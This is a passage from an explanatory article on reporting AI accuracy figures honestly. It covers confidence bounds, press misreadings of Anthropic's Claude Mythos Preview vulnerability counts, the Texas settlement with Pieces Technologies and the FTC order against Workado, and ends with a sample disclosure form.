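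The sample of 400 cannot support the fourth statement because it came from one batch. The 91% in the table is calculated for a hypothetical study in which experts check ten reports from each of 40 random projects and again find 380 correct. The calculation also assumes a correlation of 0.1 within projects, which makes the 400 verdicts about as informative as 210 independent ones.

Technical terms can mislead too. Anthropic uses "true positive rate" to mean the share of reviewed findings that security firms confirmed, which was 94.2% in November 2026. In statistics and medicine the phrase usually means recall, so a reader trained in either field could conclude that Claude had found 94.2% of all the flaws in the software. Anthropic's glossary defines the term, but a newspaper quoting the figure will probably leave the definition out.

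### Why the lower bound should come first

An estimate from a random sample is about as likely to be too high as too low, so it is a poor basis for a promise. It also doesn't show how many claims were checked. Finding 19 of 20 claims correct gives the same 95% estimate as finding 380 of 400 correct, but the exact lower bounds are 78.4% and 92.8%.

A developer that leads with the estimate may gain by checking fewer claims. Suppose ten developers each have a batch with 90% precision, and each checks 20 claims at random. There is a 73% chance that at least one finds no errors and can announce 100% precision. That developer's lower bound would be 86%.

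The estimate is still the better figure for planning. Maintainers who took the lower bound as a forecast would expect about 220 fewer genuine flaws than the sample suggests. Comparing AI systems by their lower bounds also unfairly penalizes those with fewer reviews. For these uses, a developer should give the estimate with a two-sided interval.

### What 95% confidence does not mean

The 95% confidence level describes how often the method works, not how many reports are correct. A hurried reader can easily confuse the two in this example because the share of correct reports in the sample also happens to be 95%.

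More than 5% of the bounds that developers announce can be false, even if every developer uses a valid 95% method. Suppose 100 developers each test a batch with 400 random reviews, hoping to announce "at least 90%". Eighty of the batches have a precision just under 90%, and the other 20 have 95%. About three of the 80 will pass by luck, along with nearly all of the 20, so about one announcement in eight will be false. That share would be higher if fewer batches had 95% precision.

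The confidence level also makes no allowance for lenient reviewers, a hand-picked sample or a new version of the system.

### The 198 reviews in Anthropic's April announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post published that day, that they had identified thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. As support, they cited a manual review of 198 reports, in which contractors gave exactly the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

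Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that a claim of thousands relied on "just 198 manual reviews". A random sample of 198 with 89% agreement would give a Wilson interval of 84% to 93%, which is precise enough to support a claim about thousands of reports. But Carlini and colleagues explain that they sent the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest.

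The 89% also measures agreement about severity, and two people can agree on how serious a flaw would be without establishing that it exists. The evidence that the findings were real came from elsewhere. Most of the bugs described in the post were memory errors, which a tool called Address Sanitizer can detect automatically when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues add that all 112 bugs an earlier model had sent to Firefox's makers proved genuine. Neither fact establishes the precision of the thousands of unreviewed findings.

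The post included the condition "If these results hold consistently for our remaining findings", but they did not hold. Of the findings that the model rated high or critical and reviewers had judged valid by 22 May, only 69% stayed at those levels. Reviewers disagreed with the model on every finding they rated below "high", so exact agreement on the valid findings was at most 69%. The comparison is slightly inexact because some of the 198 may have had lower ratings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

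Later evidence supports this. Help Net Security looked at 27 published findings with an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. The model's ratings differed from those of outside scorers or maintainers for 14 of them, and 13 of those 14 were too high. Only one of eight "critical" ratings was upheld.

A sound version of the April claim would have been: "The model has reported thousands of flaws that it rates high or critical. Contractors have reviewed 198 reports, mostly of the highest severity, and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. We do not yet know whether they would agree as often on the rest."

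### How the May figures changed in retelling

Anthropic's update of 22 May contained two sets of counts. Those in the text covered findings that the model rated high or critical, while those in a picture of the dashboard further down covered findings of every severity.

| | All severities | Rated high or critical by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 1,752 |
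| Valid | 1,726 | 1,587 |
| Share valid | 90.8% | 90.6% |

The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that analysis of the 6,202 candidates had identified 1,726 as valid. Reviewers had examined fewer than a third of the candidates and judged about nine-tenths of those valid. A reader who doesn't know this may divide 1,726 by 6,202, get 28%, and conclude that nearly three-quarters of the severe findings were false alarms.

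The same article mistakenly treated the 6,202 as part of the more than 10,000 severe flaws found through Project Glasswing. Anthropic counts its own open-source findings in addition to those of its partners, but its post was easy to misread. Anthropic attributed the 10,000 to "we and our approximately 50 partners" in the opening and to the partners alone in a later paragraph.

Another trade site, SecurityWeek, correctly reported 1,726 valid findings out of 1,900. It then wrote that Anthropic believed the number of severe vulnerabilities might reach 6,200 as scanning continued. But the model had already counted 6,202 before review, and reviewers had failed to confirm the severity rating for more than a third of those they examined. Anthropic expected its total to rise but gave no figure.

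Dropping a single word can turn an estimate into a stated fact. Anthropic wrote that the model had found what it "estimates" are 6,202 severe vulnerabilities. In its May report, Help Net Security wrote that 6,202 of the 23,019 issues "were" high or critical. Its later article on the unreviewed findings says that Anthropic scanned 281 projects, but the actual number was more than 1,000. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) makes clear that 281 is the number of projects that had received reports. eWeek also kept the two sets of counts separate, so it was possible to follow the original post.

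Retelling can make a programme look worse as well as better. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that 37,966 findings had led to "just 217 fixes" by 2 November. Poireault (2026) repeated the number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That figure counts the entries marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date shows 629 patched flaws, which is about three times as many but still few compared with the number of findings.

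VulnCheck also cites results from OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service, on the data-transfer tool curl. Of 34 published reports, curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. VulnCheck argues that these results cast doubt on the 94.2%. They are a good reason not to apply the 94.2% to OSS Scanner. They are weaker evidence against the figure itself, because OSS Scanner leaves validation to the maintainers, and because the security firms count a real bug as valid even if a maintainer would not treat it as a vulnerability.

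Developers can write a claim that stays accurate when quoted out of context by including the number of candidates reviewed and the total. "Security firms reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates and judged 1,726 valid" does this, while "1,726 valid findings" leaves readers to guess what the number is out of. It also helps to call unreviewed outputs "candidates" throughout, including in the headline.

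### Rewriting "nearly 3,900"

Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 severe flaws "at our current post-triage true-positive rates". Few readers would recognise this condition as an assumption that the unreviewed findings are as good as the reviewed ones. The wording also suggests the wrong rate, because Anthropic had just used "true positives" for the 90.6% that were valid, which would give about 5,600. The projection uses the 62.4% that reviewers confirmed as high or critical.

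The sentence begins with "even if Mythos Preview finds no further vulnerabilities", which makes 3,900 sound like a minimum. More scanning could raise the total, but the sentence doesn't mention that the confirmation rate could be lower among the remaining findings, which would reduce it.

A better version would be: "The model rated 6,202 findings high or critical. Reviewers have assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 at that severity. If they confirm the same share of the other 4,450, the total will be about 3,900. We did not draw the 1,752 at random, so the true total could be well above or below this." If the draw was random, Anthropic should say so instead, because that would make the projection much stronger. In either case, a headline should use 1,094, because it is the only one of these numbers that counts confirmed severe flaws.

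### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Regulators have so far treated inflated accuracy figures as ordinary deceptive advertising. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time.

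According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces had advertised that its documentation tools produced "critical" hallucinations (false or misleading outputs) at a rate under 0.001% and "severe" ones at a rate under one in 100,000, which is the same limit. In a press release on the settlement, the Texas Attorney General (2024) called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals.

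By the rule of three, supporting a severe error rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs with no severe errors. The rate also depends on the unit being counted. If each summary contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements could mean a severe error in one summary out of 2,000. The rate also depends on what counts as severe. Pieces, which was using a risk classification based on severity, told The HIPAA Journal for *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* that no industry-wide classification existed.

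The settlement runs for five years and includes no fine. When Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. It must also give customers documentation of the product's intended uses, the kinds of data or models behind it, and its known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a third-party audit of the claims as an alternative to the disclosures.

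Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said covered only the reporting of hallucination rates and didn't mention safety. The settlement therefore doesn't establish the true rate.

### Workado and the 98% detector

The US Federal Trade Commission had more specific evidence against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems, and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

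According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built, trained or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and released it free online. The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. They also published results for other kinds of text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy and other everyday writing.

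The 98.3% may have been an accurate measure of the model's performance on abstracts. Workado's mistake was to apply it to a different population, like quoting one batch's precision for every future batch. An honest advertisement could have read: "The model's developers report 98.3% accuracy on academic text. On other text their best result was 74.5%. We have not tested it on marketing copy."

The model detected 53.2% of AI-written text, which the FTC's own press release of April 2025 then reported as a 53% "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. An official compared the tool to a coin toss. But accuracy also counts the human-written text that the model correctly classified. If both published figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model was right about roughly 96% of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would be right about half of them.

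The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, forbids Workado to make any claim about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. Qualified people must have objectively produced and evaluated the tests or other evidence, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. Workado must keep its test protocols and data, any statistical analysis, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected uses. It also had to email its subscribers about the case. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order required no payment.

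Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The second group also wanted Workado to publish the tool's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined both requests, saying the order already gave enough protection. An earlier FTC notice, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence on product pages. The final order has no section imposing this duty, although its definitions still refer to one.

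Texas wanted the definition and the method next to the number, and the FTC wanted evidence that matched how customers would use the product. A confidence bound alone provides neither. Sampling error was not the central issue in either case, and the reported terms do not require a random sample or a confidence bound, so a company could comply with both sets of terms and still publish an estimate from 20 claims.

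### A disclosure form

The form below puts this information on one page. It describes an invented study of the 10,000 software reports, using the stratified results from the earlier worked example. The headline uses the exact combined bound of 89.3%, not the less reliable 92.5% from the normal approximation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline claim | With 95% confidence, at least 89% of these 10,000 reports would pass our review. |
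| Batch | 10,000 reports from version 2 of the system, covering 1,200 open-source projects. We merged duplicates and closed the list on 1 September 2026, then published its hash. |
| Definition of correct | The reviewer reproduced the flaw on the named software version. Flaws that were already public count as correct (31 in the sample). "Cannot tell" counts as not correct. |
| Selection method | Random draw within three strata, based on the system's stated confidence. The seed came from public dice rolls on 3 September. Reviewers replaced no reports. |
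| High confidence | 7,000 in the batch, 200 reviewed: 196 correct, 3 wrong, 1 undecided |
| Medium confidence | 2,500 in the batch, 150 reviewed: 135 correct, 11 wrong, 4 undecided |
| Low confidence | 500 in the batch, 50 reviewed: 30 correct, 14 wrong, 6 undecided |
| Reviewers and payment | A university chose 12 security engineers and assigned the reports at random. The developer funded the university, which paid a flat fee per verdict. Reviewers did not see the system's confidence. |
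| Disagreements | Second reviewers repeated a random 80 reviews without seeing the first verdict. They rejected three reports that the first reviewer had accepted and accepted two that the first had rejected. The counts above use the first verdicts. |
| Known reviewer error | Reviewers passed 4 of 30 planted wrong reports. Correcting for this would lower the estimate to about 93.2%. The headline bound does not include this correction. |
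| Estimate | 94.1%, weighting each stratum by its share of the batch |
| Bound and method | 89.3%, one-sided, 95% confidence. Exact Clopper–Pearson bounds at 98.33% in each stratum, weighted by size. One planned analysis. |
| Not covered | Later versions of the system, other projects, and flaws that the system missed |
| Dates | Reviews ran from 7 September to 30 October 2026. The university published the result on 10 November and lists any corrections in a public log. |
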